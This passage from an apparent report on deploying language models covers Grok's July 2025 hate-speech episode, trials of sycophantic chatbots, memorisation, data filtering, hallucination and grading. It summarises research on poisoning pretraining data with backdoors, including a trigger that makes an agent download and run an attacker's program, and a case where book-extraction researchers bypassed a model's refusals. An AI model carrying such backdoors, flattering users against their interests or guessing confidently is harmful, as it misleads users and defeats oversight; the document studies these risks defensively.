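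xAI published an explanation, which the website *Groks instructies* reproduces. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, an update to software upstream of the bot added a set of deprecated instructions to the text that the model received. Staff noticed the posts the next morning and ran experiments to find out which instructions were responsible. They blamed three lines. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another asked it to understand the "tone, context and language of the post", and the third to reply "just like a human" and keep things engaging. Together, xAI said, these lines led Grok to echo whatever came earlier in a thread, including hate speech. xAI switched the bot off at 3:13 p.m., about 16 hours after the update, and later deleted the instructions. The underlying language model had not changed, and other services that used it were unaffected.

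Two of the three lines look harmless. An instruction to understand a customer's tone would be good advice in the retailer's prompt, and a reviewer who only read the text would probably approve it. The line became dangerous on X because strangers write the posts and some are extremists. Tests on realistic hostile threads would have been more likely to reveal the problem. xAI said it normally runs such tests before a release but didn't explain why they failed to stop this update.

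Anyone who checked only Grok's published prompt could also have missed the July lines, because they came through other code. xAI had made the prompt public in May 2025, after the bot repeatedly raised false claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that xAI blamed that episode on "an unauthorized modification".

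xAI's account is useful but incomplete. PolitiFact describes a separate change over the July 4 weekend, when xAI instructed Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". The company's explanation leaves this change out. It also treats the model as blameless, although a prompt can only bring out behaviour that training has made possible, and another model might have refused to follow the same lines so far.

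Independent evidence indicates that prompts had large effects on Grok. The New York Times repeatedly asked the chatbot questions from an ideology survey, and The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* attributes most of the changes in its answers to simple edits to the prompt. But the prompts gave imprecise control over the answers. By July 11, more than half had moved to the right, but about a third had moved to the left, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025).

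Before the cause was known, the computer scientist Talia Ringer thought the posts came from an early launch of xAI's next model. She said in an Associated Press story, reprinted by Value the Markets as *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*, that a fix would probably require retraining, which would have meant preparing new data and repeating the safety tests. Deleting a few lines from the prompt is far quicker, but nearly all of the 16 hours passed before staff noticed the problem or while they investigated it with the bot still running. A prompt change can be reversed quickly only if someone is watching the output and is willing to switch the system off before knowing the cause.

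### Trials of companionship and dependence

The effects of a persona or a voice on users build up more slowly, and they are hard to separate from differences between heavy and light users. Randomised trials address this by assigning designs to users at random. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report a trial they ran for the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Each participant was in one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice with personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice of topic. The researchers used system prompts to make the voice neutral or engaging. They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence (such as distress when separated from the chatbot) and compulsive use.

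By the end, participants were on average slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. Every group used a chatbot, so the season, rather than the chatbot, could explain both changes. For the same amount of daily use, people who used either voice finished less lonely and less dependent than people who used text, but only by about a tenth of a point or less on four- or five-point scales. These differences disappeared among heavy users.

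People who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end of the trial. This is the trial's most alarming result, but also its weakest evidence about design, because participants chose how long to talk. Fang and colleagues adjusted for loneliness at the start but could not adjust for everything that happened afterwards. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week, for example, might well have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more. The two preregistered questions in OpenAI's companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), concern the voice and the task, not the amount of use.

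Comparing voice and text "for the same amount of use" has a subtler version of the same problem, because it partly undoes the random assignment. The engaging voice led people to talk for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text, so someone who talked for six minutes was fairly typical of the engaging voice group but unusually keen for the text group.

Surveys of existing users cannot separate the two effects. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because people spent less time with others. The researchers corrected statistically for the 63 per cent missing from the second survey, but people who were already withdrawing from their friends may have been more likely to keep using the service.

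*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on persona. The researchers added a fixed pattern, at five strengths, to an open model's internal calculations to make it more or less inclined to seek a relationship with the user. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of these versions, to emotional or political topics, and to a model with or without access to their earlier conversations. Participants talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

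The relationship-seeking versions raised sadness at the end of conversations by 6 points out of 100 compared with the colder versions, and raised the wish for future AI companionship by almost as much. They had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. Participants at first found them 11 points more engaging than the colder versions, but only 4 points more by the twentieth session. For every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version instead of a colder one, about one more showed a pattern of wanting the AI more while liking it less. When the conversations were also about emotional topics, the figure was one in 11.

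Differences in who chose to use the product cannot explain these results. But the results came from questionnaires rather than clinical diagnoses, and findings from ten minutes of use a day may not apply well to people who talk for hours. Moderate warmth produced more attachment than extreme warmth, which participants found off-putting. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was already closer to the moderate setting than to the neutral one.

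Memory had much less effect than its reputation suggests. Participants clearly noticed it, and it made the AI seem slightly more like a friend, but it had no effect on how much they liked the model or on their health. Four weeks may be too short for memory to have such effects. The trial also enrolled only adults, so its results are of little use in setting an age limit.

### Flattery and judgement

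Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of truth or their interests. A deployer can increase it with one sentence in the prompt. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of the GPT-4o experiment, had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with either a flattering version of the model or one instructed to treat them as being in the wrong. After eight exchanges, those with the flattering version felt about 25 per cent more in the right than those with the other version, and were about 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Because the experiment compared flattery with criticism, some of the difference could be due to the criticism.

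In a three-week trial reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 American adults to a flattering, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI. Participants with an AI had 12 conversations about personal matters. Those with the flattering version ended up less satisfied with their real social lives than those with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent as much time with other people. The effect is small, and the researchers had registered this measure as exploratory. They had also picked topics, such as ending a friendship, where uncritical support could do damage.

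*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested how chatting with an AI affects people's choices. It gave 1,500 people ten decisions each, drawn from 30 tasks such as investing money, forecasting share prices and giving to a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then chatted with an ordinary AI, chatted with one prompted to be more flattering, or had no chat, before making their choice. The ordinary AI offered 63 per cent more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet people who started on opposite sides ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had no chat. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82 per cent had predicted that they would move further apart. The more flattering AI weakened this convergence but did not push people further apart than having no chat.

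The two sets of results are compatible if the effect depends on how much new information the user receives. An investor learns something from even a slanted answer, and Conlon and Schwardmann found more convergence when the AI stated more facts. But *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) argues that a slanted choice of true facts can also mislead. In a quarrel, the model knows only what one party has typed, so it can add little except a verdict. The retailer's assistant is in both positions, since it has the order record but only the customer's account of what was in the parcel.

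Users can't be relied on to reject flattery. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabelled styles, 54.6 per cent wanted to continue with the flattering one, mostly because they felt understood. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-flattering version less useful than the ordinary one, so people seem to want only a limited amount of flattery. Labels don't solve the problem either. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested three kinds and found that they changed how people saw the AI but not how much it influenced them.

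### What warmth does for people

Many users value a warm system for good reasons. People interviewed for *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) said that AI companions had calmed them after a breakup or between therapy sessions, and one took her medication more reliably with her companion's encouragement. Another stopped both medication and therapy after his companion helped him manage stress, which the paper optimistically lists under improved well-being. Interviews show that some people feel helped, but not how many, or how they would have fared without a companion.

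The trials provide firmer support. In Fang and colleagues' trial, participants who were dependent on chatbots at the start ended up less dependent if they were given the engaging voice than if they were given text. The neutral voice, which was instructed to be professional, failed to offer support in 12.6 per cent of its messages, against 8.3 per cent for the engaging voice. It also more often overlooked users' distress without suggesting that they contact someone. These counts come from automated classifiers in an exploratory analysis. However, the engaging voice ignored users' boundaries in 14 per cent of messages, against 3 per cent for text. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, 16 per cent of those who said goodbye to the coldest version felt worse afterwards, about five times the rate for any other version.

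The benefits of memory are mostly practical, such as not having to explain an illness again, and the trials barely measured them.

Lawsuits over the deaths of young users have given companies a reason to make chatbots refuse more often. But someone who writes about suicide late at night and receives a fixed refusal may have nobody else to write to. None of these trials tested outright refusal, so the evidence that it fails people is indirect and comes mainly from results for the neutral voice. A better design would keep the conversation going, give the helpline number and bring in a person where one is available.

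Warmth and flattery are also separable, at least in short exchanges. In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues varied the tone of written replies separately from whether they took the user's side. Taking the user's side changed people's judgement, but a warm tone made no difference. A deployer can therefore make a system warm without making it agree with users.

### The retailer's instruction

In its prompt, the retailer tells the assistant to be friendly and to "keep customers satisfied". Customers prefer a refund to a refusal whether or not they are honest, so the instruction to satisfy them favours paying doubtful claims. It also makes the model more likely to give way to customers who insist, a weakness that came from training.

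The employee can measure the instruction's effect much as xAI's staff did. After disconnecting the payment tool, the employee runs several hundred old emails with doubtful claims through the assistant, with and without the instruction, and counts the refunds. If the instruction raises the number, the retailer can replace it the same day. The new text might ask the assistant to be courteous, base its decisions on the order and delivery records, and pass doubtful claims to staff.

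Customers may like this less. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people rated their satisfaction with an objective persona at 3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41 for the ordinary assistant. A manager who judges the assistant by its ratings will have a reason to restore the old instruction. The employee adds the instruction to the list, names the retailer as its owner, and writes the satisfaction target next to it.

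## Examining the training data

The retailer can rewrite its prompt in an afternoon, but it cannot change what the model learned in training. It will probably never see the training data, because providers rarely publish it. The data comes mostly from the public web and includes text generated by other models. It may contain too little about a subject the model needs to cover. It may also contain private or copyrighted text that the model can repeat, or facts that would help someone build a weapon. Someone may also have tampered with it. Tests of a finished model reveal gaps in its knowledge fairly easily but are very unlikely to reveal tampering.

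### Languages with little text

Models learn a language from examples, and the web has far more English than Zulu. *HealMed* (2026) measured the consequences in medicine by testing 14 models on 1,000 English items and on machine translations of them into eight languages, corrected by 23 physicians and other experts. On items with a fixed set of answers, average accuracy was 2 to 4 percentage points lower than in English for German, Spanish and Portuguese, about 6 points lower for Japanese, Chinese and Thai, 15 for Swahili and 29 for Zulu.

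The loss depends heavily on the model. *HealMed* compared six languages that have plenty of digital text with Thai, Swahili and Zulu. For the five proprietary models, the gap in accuracy between the two groups ranged from 1.9 to 5.5 points. Two open models, Qwen2.5-72B and Gemma 3 27B, had almost the same overall accuracy (about 65 per cent), but the gap was 27 points for Qwen and 10 for Gemma. A deployer could not tell from the overall scores how well either model would serve customers who write in Zulu.

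These results don't prove that scarce data is the cause, because outsiders don't know how much text in each language went into a given model. *HealMed* classified languages by the text and datasets available for them in general, and models did better in Thai than that classification suggests. Still, *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) found that accuracy rose with a language's resources in every model family it tested, including one advertised as supporting languages more equally.

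The gap in translation scores between high- and low-resource languages is narrowing. In *M-GATE* (2026), average scores for low-resource languages rose from 0.33 to 0.51 across successive model releases, and the best recent models reached about 0.74. Scores for high-resource languages rose only from 0.82 to 0.85, partly because they had little room to improve.

The same mechanism should affect any subject, region or group of people that the web covers thinly. But more text would not fix every error, because a model can produce false statements even after training on perfectly accurate data.

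### Text that the model can repeat

*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) distinguishes memorisation from extraction, which people often confuse. A model has memorised a piece of training data if its weights store that data in some form, and extraction occurs when the model reproduces it. Researchers usually infer memorisation from extraction, and they normally require a match of at least 50 tokens (about 37 words) because a shorter match could be a coincidence.

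Models are more likely to memorise text that is repeated in their training data. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) tested this by inserting book passages, made-up biographies and test questions into the training data. The researchers chose at random which items to insert and how many times to repeat each one, up to 256. The models had 1 billion or 8 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. More copies led to more memorisation, and the larger models needed fewer copies. The same number of copies had less effect in the larger training set. The final model did not memorise items that appeared only in the first quarter of training, while items in the last quarter were the easiest to extract.

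When the smaller training set contained 16 copies of a biography, the 8-billion-parameter model could almost always identify a missing personal detail if the questioner already knew most of the others. It was much less successful when the questioner knew only the name. Providers commonly delete duplicate documents to reduce memorisation, but this only partly solves the problem, because Wei and colleagues could also recover personal details from models trained on many different wordings of each biography.

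Commercial models can reproduce whole chapters of books. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four models that were on sale in mid-2025. They recovered 77 per cent of the first Harry Potter book from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70 per cent from Grok 3 without needing to bypass any safeguards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 96 per cent, but only after they bypassed its refusals. GPT-4.1 stopped after the first chapter.

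Harry Potter is an extreme case. The experiments covered eleven copyrighted books, and most recovered 10 per cent of a book or less. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), which tested 14 open models on 200 books, also found that models memorise parts of some works and not others. A famous book probably has many copies and quotations online, and this repetition seems to matter more than fame. When Wei and colleagues inserted passages from popular and obscure books into training data equally often, the models memorised them to a similar extent.

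The legal consequences are unsettled. Ahmed and colleagues describe two US cases in which the courts found that training can be fair use, within limits, and noted that the plaintiffs had no compelling evidence of copying in the models' output. A German court decided that both the output and the copy stored in the weights can infringe copyright, but that ruling was under appeal when they wrote.

Personal data is harder to test for, because a model may invent an address that wasn't in its training data. *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout* (Ha, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) asked the open model Llama 3.2 about 28 public figures. The model always gave a precise birthday, and it gave a consistent email address 58 per cent of the time and a consistent home address 54 per cent. Those answers could still be wrong, even when they were consistent. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026)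 avoided this problem by testing models trained on emails from the energy company Enron and counting only details that appeared in those emails. An invented home address is not a leak, but it could still lead an angry stranger to the home of someone uninvolved.

### Knowledge that providers can leave out

A model trained to refuse dangerous requests still holds the knowledge needed to answer them in its weights, and once those weights are public, most existing defences fail within several hundred steps of further training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent a model from learning such knowledge by filtering text related to biological threats out of the data before training began.

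The researchers' filter had two stages. The first flagged any document containing at least two keywords from a list, which was about 8 per cent of the pre-training documents. A small classifier could then check the flagged documents and restore harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. One version was trained without any of the flagged documents, another used the classifier for the last 50 billion tokens, and a third had no filter.

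The test questions covered harmless knowledge that serves as a proxy for knowledge about biological weapons. On the harder format, in which the models could not compare the possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not measurably reduce their general knowledge. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The filtering remained effective for up to 10,000 steps, over ten times longer than the best safeguards added after training. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text, as a company with no bad intentions might do, also quickly weakened those added safeguards, but it did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

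Filtering has limits. O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model answered well when given a passage containing the answer, so a model with a search tool could look up what it never learned. Adding a safeguard after training helped with this, but no combination of defenses withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text. Also, 300 million tokens is not an enormous amount. An attacker's main obstacle may be obtaining good material, given that the harmless proxy dataset and its test questions cost more than $200,000 to make.

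Filtering also appears to work for facts but not for tendencies such as toxicity. O'Brien and colleagues suspect the reason is that precise scientific facts come from few documents, whereas a model can be abusive without any special knowledge. That seems plausible, and it means that a provider cannot make a model well behaved through filtering alone.

The experiment's models were small and deliberately limited in ability, but there is some reason to expect similar results in larger ones. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removes individual tokens, since deleting whole documents also discards good text. According to *DETER* (2026), this form of filtering becomes more effective as models grow and, given enough computing power, tolerates some labelling mistakes. *DETER* itself instead tests using the hazardous text during pre-training to make that knowledge harder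 to add later.

### Planted documents

Anyone can publish text on the web, so anyone can try to get text into a model's training data. In a poisoning attack, an attacker plants documents to teach the model a behaviour of their choice. The behaviour is often a backdoor that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, so the model otherwise seems normal.

Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent, to poison a model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained models of each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half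 and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data and ran every combination three times.

Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. To see whether a model had learned to associate the trigger with gibberish, the researchers added the trigger to 300 test prompts and measured how unpredictable the model's output became. The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's.

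Some arithmetic shows why a fixed number matters. A poisoned document averaged 1,680 tokens. If an attacker had to supply 0.1 per cent of the data, the number of documents would be:

600 million parameters: 12 billion tokens × 0.001 ÷ 1,680 ≈ 7,100

13 billion parameters: 260 billion tokens × 0.001 ÷ 1,680 ≈ 155,000

In an experiment by Souly and colleagues, an attacker needed 250 poisoned documents whether the training set was small or large. A larger training set would have protected the model if the attacker had needed to poison a fixed share of the data. The researchers suggest that larger models learn more from each example, which makes up for the extra clean data. A larger training set also draws on more websites, which gives an attacker more places to plant documents.

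This result seems to conflict with the finding that a larger training set reduces memorisation. The number of copies may explain the difference. Wei and colleagues tested from 1 to 256 copies, and 250 poisoned documents with the same trigger are near the top of that range, where dilution may matter less.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned models to comply with harmful requests if a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000. This matters to any company that fine-tunes a model on text from its customers.

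The pre-training result has important limits. A model that produces gibberish is a nuisance, but one that leaks data or moves money would be much more useful to an attacker. In a related test, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean data slowly weakened that backdoor. The researchers did not test whether backdoors planted in pre-training survive realistic post-training, and their largest model was far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

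Two papers from 2026 address some of these gaps, although neither repeats the original experiment. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment planted on a random web page would reach a training set. About 3.4 per cent of pages had comment sections, 72 per cent of planted comments survived the extraction of text from the page, and 5.5 per cent of those survived filtering:

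0.034 × 0.72 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

At that rate, an attacker would have to try to post spam comments on about 190,000 pages to place 250 documents. Automated tools could manage that volume. The estimate comes from simulations with one public set of filters, and real websites may block many of the comments.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a more dangerous behaviour, in which a trigger made an agent run a command that would download and execute an attacker's program. They poisoned 0.1 per cent of a 100-billion-token training set, then gave the models clean post-training. When the trigger was a type of file name that could occur naturally in a user's request, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, issued the command at least once in 32 tries for 93 per cent of prompts. With a rare string of characters as the trigger, it did so for about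 10 per cent. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests of ability.

In Hu and colleagues' experiment, larger models were more vulnerable after post-training. But Graf and colleagues, who planted a preference for one brand over another, found that post-training removed more of the effect in larger models. The results may differ because the attackers planted different things. Ordinary training in how to answer questions could well correct a biased opinion about cars, but nothing in that training would correct a rule about a file name that never comes up.

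Making a model take harmful actions probably requires many more documents than making it produce gibberish, so 250 may not be enough for every attack. Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500 documents with the rare trigger, and in a single training run the agent issued the command for only 1.4 per cent of prompts. Nobody knows how many documents it would take to make a frontier model act harmfully.

### What a deployer can ask and test

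A deployer can learn something about the data without seeing it.

| Problem | Ask the provider | Test on the finished model |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps | When does the data end? How do results differ by language? | Real customer questions in each language, plus questions about recent events and products |
| Memorised text | Did you remove duplicates and personal data? Does the service block long copied passages? | Requests for known texts, counting only long matches; requests for personal details, checked against true records |
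| Dangerous knowledge | Which subjects did you filter, how much did you remove and how did you measure the result? | Specialist tests, repeated with the search tools and documents that the system will have |
| Poisoning | How do you treat comments and anonymous pages? Who can add to the fine-tuning data? | Ordinary tests will probably miss it; check what the system can do if it misbehaves |

Providers may not answer questions about their training data. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful content, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much they removed or how well the filtering worked. A refusal is still worth recording because it shows which risks the deployer is accepting on trust.

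Scores on machine-translated tests can reflect the quality of the translation as much as the model's ability. When experts corrected the Zulu translations in *HealMed*, scores on individual datasets moved by about 6 points on average, some up and some down. Chance can also distort the results of a small test. If a model handles about 90 per cent of 200 emails correctly, the result can be off by about 4 points either way. A test of that size would reveal a gap as large as the Zulu average but could easily miss one the size of the German average.

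Tests for copied text can fail if their prompts reveal too much of the answer. Cooper criticises *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, which reported that models could reproduce up to 85–90 per cent of some books. The paper prompted the models with detailed summaries of each passage, took 100 outputs per passage and counted any match of five words.

No practical test can try every possible trigger, so the better defence against poisoning is to check actions before they take effect, as Hu and colleagues recommend. The retailer's fixed refund limits would also help.

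### The retailer's newest products

Some of the retailer's products came out after the model's training cutoff, and its refund terms appear on only a few web pages. The training data includes thousands of other shops' terms. If a customer asks how long they have to return a new pair of headphones, the model may well answer "30 days" because that is common elsewhere, even if the retailer allows 14.

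The retailer can fix most of this by giving the assistant the current terms and product details with each email. This relies on the same ability that let filtered models use dangerous facts supplied to them. The employee can test the fix by asking about the 50 newest products with and without the documents. The employee can also leave some products out of the documents to see whether the assistant passes questions about them to staff or makes up an answer. Someone has to update the documents whenever the terms change.

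Fine-tuning the model on old customer emails would be a worse solution. The emails contain personal details, and text used late in training may be the easiest to extract from the model. Anyone can send an email, and a modest number of planted ones could be enough to train unwanted behavior into the model. Fine-tuning also wouldn't stop the terms from going out of date.

The employee adds gaps in the model's information about new products and refund terms to the list. The employee writes the retailer's name next to this entry, because the provider cannot train a model on terms that the retailer has not yet written.

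## Examining what training rewards

An assistant that lacks the refund terms does little harm if it passes the question to staff, but it does harm if it answers "30 days" as confidently as if it had read them. What it does depends largely on what its training rewarded. Pre-training favours probable text, and post-training favours outputs that earn a high score from a test, a human rater or another model. Developers use these measures because they can apply them millions of times, but a model can do well on all of them and still mislead its users.

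### Why pre-training leads to guesses

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes asking the open model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew. The model gave a different date each time, in July, June and January, but his birthday is in the autumn. Researchers call such confident falsehoods hallucinations.

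The paper proves that pre-training leads to some errors of this kind even if every sentence in the training data is true. The proof links two tasks, generating true statements and recognising them. In its simplest form, the result is:

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the error rate of the base model, meaning the model after pre-training only. It is the probability that a statement the model generates is false.
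- V is the set of valid statements and E is the set of plausible errors. |V| and |E| are the numbers of statements in each.
- err_iiv is the error rate on a sorting task called "Is It Valid". Half the statements in the task are true ones, drawn from the same source as the training data, and half are errors picked at random from E. The model counts as accepting a statement if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|.
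- δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. It is the gap between the share of the model's output that lies above this threshold and the share of the training text that does.

A model can fail the sorting task by accepting falsehoods or by rejecting true statements. Each falsehood it accepts has a probability above 1/|E| in its own output but only half of 1/|E| in the task, which is where the factor of two comes from. Rejecting a true statement means giving it a low probability, at most 1/|E|. If the model is well calibrated, low-probability statements make up about as much of its output as they do of the training text. At most |V| of these statements are true, so the true ones account for at most |V|/|E| of the output, and falsehoods make up the rest of the low-probability share.

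Pre-training tends to keep δ small. If the model gave too much or too little probability to the statements above the threshold, it could predict the training text better by scaling all their probabilities down or up.

When a model is asked for a person's birthday, there are 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", so the middle term of the formula is 2/364, or about 0.005. If the model gets 10 per cent of the sorting task wrong, its error rate on birthday questions is at least 2 × 0.10 − 0.005 − δ, or 19.5 per cent minus δ.

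How well a model sorts true statements from false ones depends on whether the facts follow a pattern. Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns, but a stranger's birthday can't be worked out from other people's. For such arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues derive a second bound from the singleton rate, which is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. Alan Turing showed that the share of items seen once in a sample estimates the chance that the next item will be new. If 20 per cent of birthday facts appear once, then about 20 per cent of further birthday questions from the same source will concern people absent from the training data. The model will usually still give a date, because the text it learned to imitate mostly does, and that date will almost always be wrong. A base model should therefore get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.

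That figure is approximate. The full bound subtracts δ, the small term 2/364 and a statistical margin that depends on N, the number of training examples:

(35 + 6 ln N) / √N

With a million examples, the margin is almost 12 percentage points, which lowers the guaranteed minimum error rate from 20 per cent to about 8. With 100 million examples, the margin is about 1.5 points, which leaves 18 per cent. The bound also assumes that users ask about people in the same proportions as the training data mentions them. Users who mostly ask about celebrities would see far fewer errors.

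The singleton rate doesn't explain every hallucination. As the theory predicts, models rarely get national capitals wrong, because capitals appear many times in the training data. But published books and articles also tend to appear many times, and models have often invented references. The journal version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), suggests that neural networks are a poor way to store a catalogue. Counting letters is a similar case. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3, probably in part because it receives the word in chunks rather than letters. A related model, which spells the word out before answering, gets the count right.

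### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, argue that no model can be free of hallucination. Their simplest proof lists all possible models and questions, and pairs each model with a different question. It then defines the "true" answer to each question to be different from the paired model's answer, so every model on the list is wrong at least once.

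The proof is valid, but it has little bearing on refunds or birthdays. For each model, it constructs a set of truths specifically to defeat it. It also treats any answer other than the designated one as a hallucination, including "I don't know". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, rejects the claim that hallucination is inevitable, because a model can decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues give the trivial example of a program that uses a stored list of questions and answers and a calculator, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. This program is badly calibrated in their sense, so their bound does not require it to make any errors.

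The bound therefore applies to base models, while most people use models that have also had post-training. Another objection is to an earlier version. *Innovation* (2026) points out that one form of the bound that Kalai and Santosh Vempala published in 2024 no longer implies a minimum hallucination rate once the training set is large enough, and it offers new lower bounds to supplement the old ones. This weakness doesn't show that more data would cure hallucination, because the 2025 bound for arbitrary facts doesn't share it, since its statistical margin shrinks as the data grows. More data could still help by repeating facts that used to appear only once, but it also brings in new facts that appear only once.

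### Grading that favours guessing

Post-training reduces hallucinations and could teach a model to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist because of the tests developers use to judge their models. These tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can raise a model's score but never lower it.

A penalty for errors changes when guessing is the best choice. If a right answer scores one point, an error loses L points, and the model's answer has a probability c of being right, a guess scores c − (1 − c)L on average. "I don't know" scores zero, so guessing is better only when c is greater than L/(1 + L). The table gives the average score for a guess.

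| Chance of being right | No penalty | Error costs 1 point | Error costs 3 points | Error costs 9 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

On a test that gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for no answer and no penalty for a wrong one, a model with only a 30 per cent chance of being right should still guess, because guessing raises its expected score. If a wrong answer loses 9 points, the model should answer only when it is more than 90 per cent likely to be right.

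OpenAI's results on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, show how much the scoring rule matters. The older model o4-mini answered 24 per cent of questions correctly and 75 per cent wrongly, and declined 1 per cent. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22 per cent right and 26 per cent wrong, and declined 52 per cent. The older model scores two percentage points higher on accuracy alone, but if each error subtracted one point, it would score −51 per 100 questions and the newer one −4. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for admitting uncertainty.

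The 2026 paper tests the remedy of stating the scoring rule in the question. It runs four leading models on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions, with and without a safety check in which the model answers twice and declines if its two answers disagree.

| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | The same, with the check | Score when told an error costs 1 point | The same, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
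| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check reduced errors in every model, but it also lowered accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With a penalty for errors, the check improved every score. Most of the improvement came from the penalty itself, because the check also raised all four scores when the researchers deducted points without telling the models. Telling the models about the penalty also made them guess less, even without the check, but they still guessed too often. With a penalty of 3 or 9 points per error, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by declining every question.

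Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state how sure they want a model to be. A deployer can specify this for them in the system prompt, but these results suggest that an instruction alone will not be enough.

The case against right-or-wrong grading is still mostly an argument about incentives. Benchmarks influence which models developers choose and which techniques they keep, but they are not necessarily the reward in training. OpenAI itself says that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. A direct test would be to train two otherwise identical models under different scoring rules and compare their errors.

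### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Tests with fixed answers at least give no credit for wrong answers. User ratings may, because people often rate a reply before they can know whether its advice was good. In April 2025, OpenAI gave user ratings more influence over GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the updated version within days.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company normally updated the model. After fine-tuning, it used reinforcement learning with several reward signals, including whether answers were correct, safe and liked by users. Developers tested many small changes separately and combined the promising ones into a single update.

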